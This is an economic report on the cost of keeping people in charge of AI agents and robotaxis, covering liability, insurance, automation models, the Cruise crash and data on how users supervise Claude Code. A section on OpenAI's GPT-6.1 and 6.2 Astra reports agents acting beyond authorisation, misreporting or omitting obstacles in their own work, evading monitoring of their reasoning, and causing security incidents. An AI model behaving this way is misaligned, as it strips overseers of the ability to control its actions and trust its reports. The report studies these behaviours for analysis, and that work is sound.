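A company that lets an agent deal with its customers is responsible for what the agent tells them. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to give him the discount. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

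That is about US$600. In the earlier customer-service example, replacing an employee with an agent saved about $5 a case, so the agent would still save money if it made a $600 mistake less than once in 120 cases. For routine questions, a company may therefore spend less by paying for its agent's mistakes than by employing someone to prevent them. The calculation changes if the same wrong answer goes to thousands of customers before anyone notices.

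Companies that sell agents usually limit their own liability by contract, so the customer pays for most errors that get past review. A professional who uses an agent is more exposed to liability. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. They couldn't blame the software, because lawyers are responsible for the filings they sign. Doctors, auditors and engineers have similar duties. For the seller, these professionals do the same job as the owner of a supervised car, since they check the system's work and take the blame when it fails.

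Insurers have started to exclude AI errors from ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One changes a company's general liability policy so that it no longer covers injury, property damage or "personal or advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurers had asked for the wording, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A defence lawyer told Carrier Management (2026) that by July insurers were increasingly applying to state regulators to use it.

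A wrong figure in a report rarely injures anyone or damages property, so these exclusions don't apply to many of the errors that office agents make. Professional liability insurance is more likely to cover those errors. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has written a broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute". If exclusions like this spread, a firm could lose coverage for work that an agent drafted, even if an employee had reviewed it.

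Fenwick compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded the risk from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for it. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling separate cover for AI, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, which pays for some losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. An insurer that can price an agent's errors takes over part of the reviewer's role, because the customer then has someone besides the reviewer to pay for them.

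### When the signature is the product

In some trades the law requires a qualified person to approve the work. A city may refuse a building plan without a licensed engineer's signature, and investors need an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. Even if an agent produces a perfect plan, the firm can't sell it to a customer who needs a signed one without an engineer. That customer is paying for the engineer's supervision, and the agent only lowers the cost of the rest of the work.

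Suppose an engineer who earns $100 an hour needs 20 hours to design a small structure by hand, or four hours to check an agent's design. Labour falls from $2,000 to $400, and the remaining human share, *h*, is 0.2. If one checked design in 1,000 contains an escaped error that costs $1 million, the expected liability is $1,000 a design. To break even, the firm has to charge at least

*wV* + *pL* = $400 + $1,000 = $1,400,

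where *V* is the checking time in hours, *w* the hourly wage, *p* the chance of an escaped error and *L* its cost. Here liability costs two and a half times as much as the labour, the reverse of the position in a taxi. Removing the engineer would save at most $400, and if the share of designs with a costly error rose from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the extra liability would be $1,000.

So supervised AI can capture most of the available value in these trades (80% of the labour in this example), and the engineer's approval is part of what the customer pays for. The firm still has a reason to shorten the check, because an engineer who signs after one hour instead of four saves it $300 on every design. Errors missed in the shorter check may not appear until years after the client has paid.

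## When is it cheaper to keep the person than to remove them?

A firm that doesn't need a licensed professional's signature can decide how much human work to keep. Economists have modelled that choice and reached different answers. In some models, an economy produces most when machines can work without people. In others, a firm minimizes its costs by automating only part of the work, and may never automate the rest.

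### Idle computers

In Ide and Talamàs' *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), every job contains a problem of unknown difficulty, and a person or an AI agent finishes the job only if they know enough to solve it. Anyone who gets stuck can ask for help, which takes some of the helper's time. The model compares autonomous AI, which can take on jobs and give advice, with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise people.

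Suppose an economy has ten people who can each solve 30% of problems, and enough computing power to run 1,000 agents that can each solve 60%. A job takes an hour and a request for help takes half an hour. If the agents can only give advice, the people ask for help with seven of their ten jobs each hour and finish six instead of three. Those requests keep three or four agents busy and leave the other 996 idle. If the agents can also work alone, the idle ones finish nearly 600 more jobs an hour. Ide and Talamàs prove that output is always higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only advise, because a ban on working alone leaves some computing power idle.

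The proof assumes that there is more computing power than people can use, and more jobs than people and agents together can do. The second assumption fails for a department that needs only 1,000 documents a year, which gains nothing from a thousandth agent. The model also assumes that an agent always detects when it can't solve a problem, and that a failed job produces no output and does no damage. Firms check AI output mainly because real agents sometimes deliver wrong answers that look right, so the model leaves out the main benefit of supervision.

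Autonomous AI doesn't eliminate people in this model either, since the most knowledgeable people help agents that get stuck. An expert who can solve 90% of problems could serve five of the agents above, which would make two requests an hour between them. With the expert's help, the agents would finish 4.5 jobs an hour instead of three. The expert adds 1.5 jobs an hour by answering questions, but would finish only 0.9 working alone. Remote assistance for driverless taxis works similarly. The model supports letting machines work without constant human involvement, but also keeping experts for the hard cases.

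Autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable people most, whereas the least knowledgeable gain most from AI that only gives advice. A government that restricted autonomy would therefore make pay more equal but lose some output.

### The human bottleneck

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, considers a task with two essential steps, neither of which can fully replace the other. If machines can do only the first step, human work on the second limits output, however many machines there are. In a simple case of his model, in which the steps have equal weight, output is

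2/(1/*M* + 1/*L*),

where *M* is the amount of machine work and *L* the amount of human work, both starting at 1. The table shows what happens when *M* grows and *L* stays the same.

| Machine work | Output | Workers' share of output | Wage compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.0x |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% | 1.8x |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 3.3x |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 3.9x |
| No limit | 2.00 | 100% | 4.0x |

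If machines can do both steps, the ceiling disappears. Output then grows with the number of machines, and workers' share of it falls towards zero.

This model describes a whole economy. A single firm can escape the ceiling by hiring a second person, but every other firm wants to hire too, so wages rise. The saving formula assumes a fixed wage, at which the last few minutes of human work are hardly worth eliminating. If the wage quadruples, eliminating those minutes saves four times as much. So partial automation across an economy could gradually give each firm more reason to automate fully.

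Growiec's examples are less convincing than his model. The bookseller Borders automated its stock-keeping and put its catalogue online, but Growiec says Amazon defeated it by getting books to customers without any human input. Amazon employs many people in warehouses and deliveries. Removing the shop assistant was enough for it to win, and it kept people for much of the remaining work.

### Why the last errors cost the most

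*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as a choice of how accurate to make the machine. More accuracy saves more labour, but each improvement costs more than the one before. A firm should stop when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. It may reach full automation before then, stop partway, or find that even a basic system costs more than it saves.

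Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on a task. A system that does half the work costs $10,000 a year, and the cost rises steeply as the system does more of the work (second column). The last column shows what each firm pays if 100 identical firms share one system.

| Work done by the AI | Cost of the AI | Total cost for one firm | Total cost per firm if 100 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
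| 50% | $10,000 | $510,000 | $500,100 |
| 90% | $90,000 | $190,000 | $100,900 |
| 95% | $190,000 | $240,000 | $51,900 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $1,000,000 | $19,900 |
| 99.9% | $9,990,000 | $9,991,000 | $100,900 |

A firm acting alone should stop at 90%, because going on to 95% would cost another $100,000 and save only $50,000 of labour. If 100 firms share the system, they should go on to 99%. On this curve the AI costs *k*(1/*h* − 1), where *h* is the remaining human share and *k* is $10,000, and the total cost is lowest when

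*h* = √(*k*/*W*),

where *W* is the combined wage bill of the firms that share the system. A hundred times as much labour therefore cuts the best human share to a tenth. If the system also had a fixed cost of $1 million a year, one firm alone wouldn't automate at all, but 100 firms would pay only $10,000 each and still go to 99%.

On this curve, automation never replaces the last person, because perfect accuracy would cost an infinite amount. In Li and colleagues' model, full automation has a finite cost, because the machine only has to match the accuracy people typically achieve.

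They estimated the real curve for computer vision by training an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. To convert accuracy into labour, they assumed that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. For example, sorting a picture into one of eight equally likely categories takes three yes-or-no questions. If the AI narrows the choice to two categories, only one question is left, so the AI has saved two-thirds of the labour.

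| Task | Labour saved by a small system | Labour saved by a medium system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| 500 categories | 35.1% | 75.1% |

The medium system needs four times as much data. It also costs 100 times as much to train, because it is 20 times larger and trains for five times as many steps. It cuts the remaining labour only from about 20% to 9% for the simple task, but from 65% to 25% for the harder one, where the extra accuracy is much more likely to be worth paying for.

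But a cost 100 times higher may still be low. The medium system has only 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues note that very large models would easily achieve full automation on tasks of reasonable complexity. Their cost table also describes the chip as a 4-teraflop model, which performs 4 trillion operations a second, but lists its speed as 4 trillion an hour. This may be only a labelling error, but if the calculation used the hourly speed, it greatly overstated the cost of the last points of accuracy.

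### What 420 vision tasks show

Li and colleagues applied the model to the American economy using 420 tasks that depend partly on sight, such as inspecting baggage and classifying animals. They asked 3,778 people how often workers make mistakes on these tasks. They call these respondents domain experts, but they recruited them through the survey platform Prolific and accepted anyone with two years' work experience who claimed to know the task. GPT-4o estimated how many separate visual judgments each task requires, and five researchers checked its estimates.

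If every firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for work that accounts for only 10.8% of the pay that computer vision could replace. Partial automation makes up 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation 2.4. If one system serves the whole economy, the total rises to 99.6%, of which full automation makes up 95.8 points. Even then, that work accounts for less than 4% of all American pay, because most work doesn't consist of visual tasks.

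Most of the jump from 10.8% to 99.6% comes from the fixed cost of engineers, and little of it from the rising cost of accuracy. Li and colleagues put the engineering cost at $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it. Over five years that is about $3.5 million in present value, so a firm with a $500,000 wage bill for a task shouldn't automate it even if accuracy is free. More than 99.99% of firms would adopt nothing. These engineering costs come from one IBM project on forecasting, not vision, and a firm that can adapt an existing model may now pay much less.

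Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best choice in the long run. Their results support this for firms that build their own systems, but strongly contradict it when the whole economy shares a system. Even sharing within a narrowly defined industry raises the total to 96.7%, and where partial automation is the best choice at that level, the machine does 93.4% of the visual work on average.

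Even when an industry shares a system, whether automation is worthwhile still depends on the kind of task. Airport security screeners mostly choose among fewer than ten categories, and nearly all their visual work is worth automating fully. Zoologists may have to distinguish more than 250 kinds of animal. Visual tasks take up 13% of their time, but only about 6% is worth automating, and only partially.

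The model also leaves out review time, which makes partial automation look cheaper than it often is. A radiologist who receives a shortlist of two diagnoses still has to look at the scan. In GDPval's calculation, reviewing GPT-4o's output left experts with more work than before. Li and colleagues' model can't show such an increase, because in it the person continues from where the machine stopped.

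### Do robotaxis and agents share their costs?

A robotaxi company uses the same software across its whole fleet, so it is more like an industry that shares a common system than a small firm that has its own. But each company still has to develop its own software, put sensors on every car, and pay to launch in each new city.

At Waymo's scale in February 2026, remote staff would cost about $12 million a year in the $20-an-hour example. Eliminating them would require software that never needs advice, even at a flooded junction or badly marked roadworks. If that software costs more than $12 million a year to develop and maintain, keeping the staff is cheaper. With ten times as many rides and the same staff time per ride, the break-even cost would be over $120 million a year. Remote assistance could therefore be the cheapest arrangement for many years and still eventually cost more than replacing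 it.

Developers of general AI agents spread their costs even more widely, by training one model and selling it to thousands of companies for many kinds of work. Li and colleagues, by contrast, assume a separate system for each visual judgment. Sharing one model's costs among many companies favours full automation of tasks that are much the same everywhere, such as answering a customer who has forgotten a password.

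Some costs still recur with each customer. The customer has to connect the agent to its files, explain its own rules and check enough output to learn how often the agent makes mistakes. For a task that an employee does twice a month, this testing would take years to pay for itself, so the customer should keep checking every result.

### Better work on what is left

So far this report has treated the person only as a cost, but when a machine takes over one task, the person can spend more time on the others and may do them better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies this effect in work where the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

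Suppose a lawyer has six hours for a client and spends two hours each on reviewing documents, planning strategy and negotiating. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the service is the three qualities multiplied together. A machine can do any of the tasks with a quality of 2, as good as the lawyer's work in two hours.

| Tasks the machine does | Lawyer's hours on each remaining task | Value of the service |
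|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| One | 3 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
| Two | 6 | 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 |
| All three | – | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

The first task took a third of the lawyer's time. If the lawyer used the time saved to serve more clients at the old quality, output would rise 1.5 times. If the lawyer spent it on the same client, the service would become 2.25 times as valuable. Automating the last task, negotiation, then cuts the value from 24 to 8, because the machine's negotiating is worth a third as much as that of a lawyer giving it full attention. If each point of value is worth $50 to the client, the 16 points lost are worth $800 a day, so the firm should keep any lawyer who costs less than that.

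The result depends on how much attention improves the work. If quality rises only with the square root of the hours, automating the first task makes the service 1.5 times as valuable, which is no more than the lawyer could gain by taking more clients. Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the return on automating the others. A firm may therefore ignore a steadily improving technology for years and then automate several tasks at once.

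In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer has to sort routine scans and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. He also allows that lawyers who lose 90% of their tasks may have less to do, in which case firms will need fewer of them. Much depends on whether better or cheaper service attracts more clients. The effect on pay is also uncertain, because a worker's remaining tasks may become more valuable, but the worker has less bargaining power once the firm could credibly automate those tasks too.

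Little of this applies to a safety driver, who gains no free time from better software. It could apply to people who review an agent's work, but only if their employer lets them spend the time they save on improving quality. The software company that He and colleagues studied used the extra capacity to produce more work instead.

### Checking once at the end

A firm can also keep the person but reduce the number of checks. In *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025) model a job as a sequence of steps. In what they call an AI chain, AI does several consecutive steps, passing each result directly to the next, and a person checks only the final output.

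Suppose a person takes 100 minutes to produce a report by hand, in five steps of 20 minutes each. Instructing the AI and checking its result takes 10 minutes, whether the result covers one step or all five. When a check fails, the AI redoes only the failed step if a person checks each step, but starts over if they check only the finished report. The table shows the average time the person spends.

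| AI's success rate on each step | Check after every step | Check only the final report |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83 minutes | 129 minutes |
| 80% | 63 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 90% | 56 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 51 minutes | 11 minutes |

If each step succeeds 60% of the time, all five succeed only 8% of the time, so checking once takes longer than doing the work by hand. Above about 67%, checking once is quicker than checking every step. At 90%, the remaining human share is 0.17 instead of 0.56, and a person still approves every report.

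Chaining can even make it worthwhile to give AI a step that it does badly. Suppose the AI succeeds 95% of the time on the first and third of three steps but only 40% on the second. Checking the second step on its own would take 25 minutes, so it would be faster for a person to do it by hand in 20. The three steps would then take 41 minutes. Letting the AI do all three and checking once takes 28, because the person doesn't have to stop and check between steps.

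These savings disappear if the final check misses mistakes made in earlier steps. A reader can quickly see that a chart is missing from a report, but not that the AI dropped half the data before drawing it. Finding that mistake might require repeating the first step. Chaining therefore works best where the final result is easy to test, as in the Bun port, where the tests could run regardless of how the agents had done the work.

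Demirer and colleagues found some evidence that people already use AI this way. The tasks people give to AI tend to be next to each other in an occupation's workflow. Among occupations with similar overall exposure to AI, those where the steps suited to AI are scattered use it less. The same kind of step is also more likely to be automated in occupations where AI does the neighbouring steps. But another AI model supplied the order of the steps, so the pattern partly depends on whether that order matches how people in these jobs work.

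### When each side holds

The models differ mainly in what they assume about volume, errors and the value of human work, and a simple condition can combine these. Suppose a firm produces *N* units a year and the remaining human work costs *hwt* per unit. Removing the person adds *e* per unit in the cost of errors and loses *b* per unit in the value of whatever else the person contributed. Making the machine good enough to work alone, and checking that it is, costs *A* a year. Removing the person pays if

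*N*(*hwt* − *e* − *b*) > *A*.

Sharing a system among many firms increases *N*, so a large *A* matters less. This is why Li and colleagues find so much more full automation when the whole economy shares a system. But if *e* and *b* together exceed *hwt*, the firm loses money on every unit, so more volume can't help.

A firm should keep the structural engineer from the earlier example whether it sells 10 designs a year or 10 million, because the engineer costs less than the errors the firm would risk without one. For Waymo, remote help costs about 59 cents a ride. If removing it stranded one more car per 1,000 rides, at $600 for the rescue and the delay, those stranded cars would add an average of 60 cents to the cost of each ride, and the remote staff would be worth keeping at any scale.

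If a reviewer of office documents only catches errors, reviewing every document becomes harder to justify as models improve. At GDPval's $86 per review and GPT-5's 1.8% rate of catastrophic results, a reviewer who caught all of those results would be worth keeping if each would otherwise have cost more than about $4,800. If a better model reduced the rate to 0.1%, that threshold would rise to $86,000. The firm may still want to check a sample.

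The case for removing the person is stronger when human time limits how much a firm can produce, because *N* then rises once the person is gone. This happens in Ide and Talamàs' model economy, where many jobs are left undone. A company that needs only one set of accounts gains nothing this way, and if its accountant also gives good business advice, *b* may exceed the accountant's pay.

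## What do firms do when supervision is costly and the system is not yet reliable?

A firm that wants to stop paying supervisors can either make the system reliable enough to run unsupervised or stop checking its work and accept the errors. Both save the same wages, but making the system reliable takes years of spending before it saves any money, while skipping checks costs nothing until something goes wrong.

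Firms have a good commercial reason to choose reliability, because they can't sell a product as autonomous for long unless it works unattended. Customers who can't trust it will keep supervising it, however it is advertised, and will pay only what a supervised product is worth to them. An office that buys an agent to work overnight will soon cancel if somebody has to redo the work every morning.

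This argument assumes that whoever stops checking also pays for the errors. Suppose a firm gives an agent a million tasks a year. Checking each result costs $4 and catches every error. Without checks, errors cause an average of $5 in damage per task. For $2 million a year, or $2 per task, the firm could make the agent reliable enough to cut that damage to $1 per task. The table shows the firm's cost per task.

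| Arrangement | Firm pays for all the damage | Firm pays for a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Check every result | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Stop checking | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| Make the agent reliable, then stop checking | $3.00 | $2.25 |

A firm that pays for all the damage should invest in reliability. If other people bear three-quarters of the damage, the firm saves most by not checking, although that has the highest total cost. The firm's best choice changes from not checking to investing when it pays for half the damage. With only 100,000 tasks, the same investment would cost $20 per task, so a firm that paid for all the damage would keep its reviewers.

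### The cost of automating and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will increasingly deploy AI without checks, because automating work is getting cheaper faster than checking it. In their model, the cost of automating a task is

*c*ₐ = *H*/(*C* × *K*),

where *H* measures how complex the task is, *C* is computing power and *K* is the knowledge the system can draw on, both public and private. Ten times the computing power cuts the cost to a tenth. The cost of checking is

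*c*ᵥ = *w* × *t*/*S*,

where *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is their experience, and *t* is how long it takes for the truth about the result to come out. That is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Computing power doesn't appear in this formula. Experience makes checking faster, but experts are expensive, and one who works twice as fast for three times the pay costs 50% more per check.

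A firm automates a task when the cost of automating it, *c*ₐ, is below the wage. It can afford to check the work when the cost of verification, *c*ᵥ, is below its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety. If a person costs $100 a task and the budget is $50, the firm automates when *c*ₐ is below $100 and can afford to check the work when *c*ᵥ is below $50.

| Task | Cost to automate now | With 10 times the computing power | Cost to check |
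|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug that automated tests cover | $20 | $2 | $5 |
| Write a market report | $200 | $20 | $40 |
| Choose a ten-year investment | $800 | $80 | $500 |

At first the firm automates only the bug fix, which it can afford to check. With ten times the computing power it can automate all three tasks, but checking the investment is still far too expensive. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that firms can automate minus the share they can check. Here the gap rises from minus a third, when the firm can automate one task and check two, to plus a third, when it can automate all three but still check only two.

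A firm could still leave the investment to a person. Catalini and colleagues expect it to use the agent anyway if the firm's own expected losses are smaller than the cost of checking, which leaves other people with the rest of the risk. The right-hand column of the first table shows this case.

A firm might also use another AI to check the work, which gets cheaper as computing power grows. But the checker may miss the same kinds of errors that the agent makes. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and the checker misses 10% of the errors it is able to detect. If it is able to detect all of them, 10 get through. If it is able to detect only half, 55 get through, made up of the 50 it can't detect and 5 of the rest. A firm that wrongly trusts such a check may be worse off than if it knew the work was unchecked.

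These curves are assumptions, not estimates from data, and the conclusion depends heavily on some of them. In the simplified version of the model, Catalini and colleagues take wages, the growth of computing power and the verification budget as given. Whether a firm checks depends largely on that budget. In the million-task example, a firm that pays for all the damage would spend up to $5 a task to prevent it, so it would check at a cost of $4, while a firm that pays for a quarter of the damage would spend at most $1.25 and would not check. Courts, insurers and customers can change the budget by changing how much of the damage the firm pays for.

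The time *t* isn't fixed either. In the Bun port, automated tests exposed mistakes within days that users might otherwise have taken months to find. Catalini and colleagues count such tests as machine work and limit human oversight to what nobody can yet measure, so human checking stays expensive partly by definition. They also count as a cost the whole time a checker is responsible for a result, even if the checking takes an hour. That makes sense for an investor who must live with a bad decision for ten years, but a firm with thousands of such risks could average them out or insure against them.

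The model also includes a checking cost for each task, whereas a developer can test a system once and spread the cost over every customer. If a $10 million test programme covers a billion tasks, it adds a cent to each. Testing won't catch every mistake, but it can show that a system isn't fit to work alone.

The model fits the early market for AI. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular products were chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code, whose output people can judge in seconds. If customers had been willing to buy unchecked work from the start, there would have been less reason for sales to begin with these products.

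### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, removed its safety drivers in San Francisco and then lost its business. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, but its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. A safety driver would probably have kept the car stopped.

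Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not showing officials the dragging at first. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. When it resumed testing autonomous driving in 2024, it put safety drivers back in the cars. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the technical work back to driver assistance for private cars, which customers must supervise.

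Cruise recalled 950 cars after the crash. Keeping a safety driver in each of them day and night, at $20 an hour, would have cost about $166 million a year. GM expected to save far more, over $1 billion a year, by closing the business.

What happened to Cruise is strong evidence that removing supervision too early can badly damage a company, but the crash was only part of the reason Cruise closed. GM cited the time and money it would need to expand the business, and growing competition. Ford and Volkswagen had shut their self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable crash. Cruise might also have kept its permits if it had been more open with the regulator.

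The Cruise case supports one half of Catalini's model. Like Waymo and Tesla, Cruise took human supervisors out of its cars long before it had driven enough miles to prove that the cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers. But the model gives little weight to how quickly a failure can hurt the company. A robotaxi crashes in public with the company's name on the car, and a regulator can take away the company's permit within weeks. Very few mistakes in office work are as easy to see or trace.

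### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had built it to complete difficult work from start to finish with little human interaction. To leave it unsupervised, a customer would need it to stay within its authorised tasks and report its actions accurately, and it did not do either reliably.

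Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had improved in other ways, handling complex tasks better and giving up less often. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. An agent that pushes past obstacles instead of stopping at each one saves its user time, but some obstacles, such as a missing permission, are there on purpose.

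An agent takes longer to supervise when its reports are inaccurate. Suppose an agent does work that would take a person six hours, and its user spends five minutes reading its summary. If the user can trust the summary, the remaining human share, *h*, is about 0.014. If they have to spend an hour checking everything the agent did, *h* is about 0.17, twelve times as high.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a planned launch while competing fiercely with Anthropic is good evidence for the commercial case for reliability. But the delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the planned October launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on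 most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2, which in one respect reported its work less honestly than GPT-6, the model it replaced. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1, partly for misreporting. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI disclosed the problem, which gives customers a reason to check the model's summaries, but it evidently didn't think it had to fix the problem before selling the model.

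OpenAI still offered agents that work unattended. On 29 September, the day after news of the shelving, it added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation (OpenAI, 2026). The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents that run on that earlier model.

Agents working without close supervision caused several security incidents at AI companies in 2026, and the companies lost some work as a result. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is 3% of a year's training. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it used a great deal of computing power to have agents search its systems for weaknesses. Investors hadn't abandoned the company, which was still raising money in November at a valuation of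 $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI kept its most capable models off the internet when it resumed training, Business Standard reported in *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company decided that it could not rely on either its monitoring or the models' own behaviour. Limiting what the models can reach reduces the damage from mistakes without paying people to watch for them, though it does not make mistakes rarer. A customer's agent is harder to restrict in this way because it often needs the internet to be useful.

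### How people supervise Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public data on how users supervise agents. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can switch to approving everything in advance. Anthropic compared new users with those who had used Claude Code for hundreds of sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

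| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved in advance | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users require fewer approvals but interrupt almost twice as often. Anthropic thinks they have changed how they supervise and are still paying attention. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, while in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or give it missing information in about 3% of turns.

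These figures don't measure how many errors the users missed. People who didn't trust Claude may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, in which case the experienced group was more trusting from the start.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The length of the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that its models could already work more independently than users let them. But the rise would also be smooth if users gradually stopped worrying, whether or not they had new evidence that Claude was reliable.

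Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence of reliability. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the success rate is accurate, the staff reduced supervision as the work improved, as the commercial argument for reliability predicts.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones, which have too many steps to approve one by one. About 0.8% of the actions, or around 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications. Anthropic couldn't see whether someone reviewed the work later, so the true amount of supervision could be higher.

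Removing approvals leaves customers more dependent on the software around an agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined how much 63 public sources, including research papers and technical documents, reveal about that software. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's activity. Only six clearly showed when someone could stop the agent, four showed a check independent of the agent, and two showed how to undo the damage. Companies may have controls that they don't describe, and the sample favoured unusually detailed sources. Still, a customer who reads such documents will learn much more about how to review an agent's mistakes than about how to prevent or repair them.

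### Reviewers who lose practice

If a firm keeps its reviewers, they may catch fewer errors over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI wears down the skills people need to oversee it. When an agent keeps asking for approval, users stop reading what they approve. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose practice and know less about each case. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a system improves, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for its rare failures.

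Lijo's checking formula shows how large this effect could be. In his example, when 10% of drafts contain an error that takes five minutes to find, the best check lasts 12.3 minutes and leaves errors in 0.85% of drafts. Suppose that, after a year of mostly approving the agent's work, the reviewer needs ten minutes to find the same error. If they still check for 12.3 minutes, the firm pays the same wages, but errors remain in 2.9% of drafts, more than three times as many. The best check now lasts 17.7 minutes and still leaves errors in 1.7% of drafts.

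Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of older automated systems and early research on AI. They cite evidence that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts may be sensible when errors are rare, so they don't prove that the programmers have lost skill. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often counts against the idea that they simply stop paying attention. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to plant errors in the work and test the same reviewers before and after a long period of using agents.

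Catalini and colleagues worry more about people who never acquire the skill. In their model, a person's experience *S* changes each year by

δ*E*^γ(*P* + σ*Q*)^(1 − γ) − *dS*,

where *E* is time spent studying, *P* is time spent on routine work, *Q* is simulated practice, and σ is how realistic the simulation is. The constant δ sets how fast people learn, γ sets how much study matters compared with practice, and *d* is the share of experience that fades each year. Study and practice multiply each other, so if agents take over all the routine work and nothing replaces it, study alone adds no experience. With *d* at 10%, half of the existing experience would be gone in about seven years. At the same wage, checking would then cost twice as much.

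Firms can slow this decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pausing at important decisions, rotating reviewers so that they don't tire, and keeping up reviewers' skills in the work itself. If reviewing an agent's output takes a fifth as long as doing the work, and the reviewer spends one hour in ten working by hand, the remaining human share rises only from 0.20 to about 0.22. Practice therefore adds little labor for a firm that means to rely on its reviewers, but a firm that expects to remove them in two years has little reason to provide it.

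### Which behaviour does a market reward?

Prices would provide one test. In the million-task example, a buyer who pays for all the damage would spend $4 a task on checking the less reliable agent. The reliable agent still does $1 of damage a task, so this buyer should be willing to pay up to $3 more for it. A buyer who pays for a quarter of the damage wouldn't check and would offer only $1 more, which is less than the $2 it costs to make the agent reliable. If agents with similar abilities and very different error rates sell for the same price, either buyers aren't paying for most of the errors or they can't tell which agent is more reliable.

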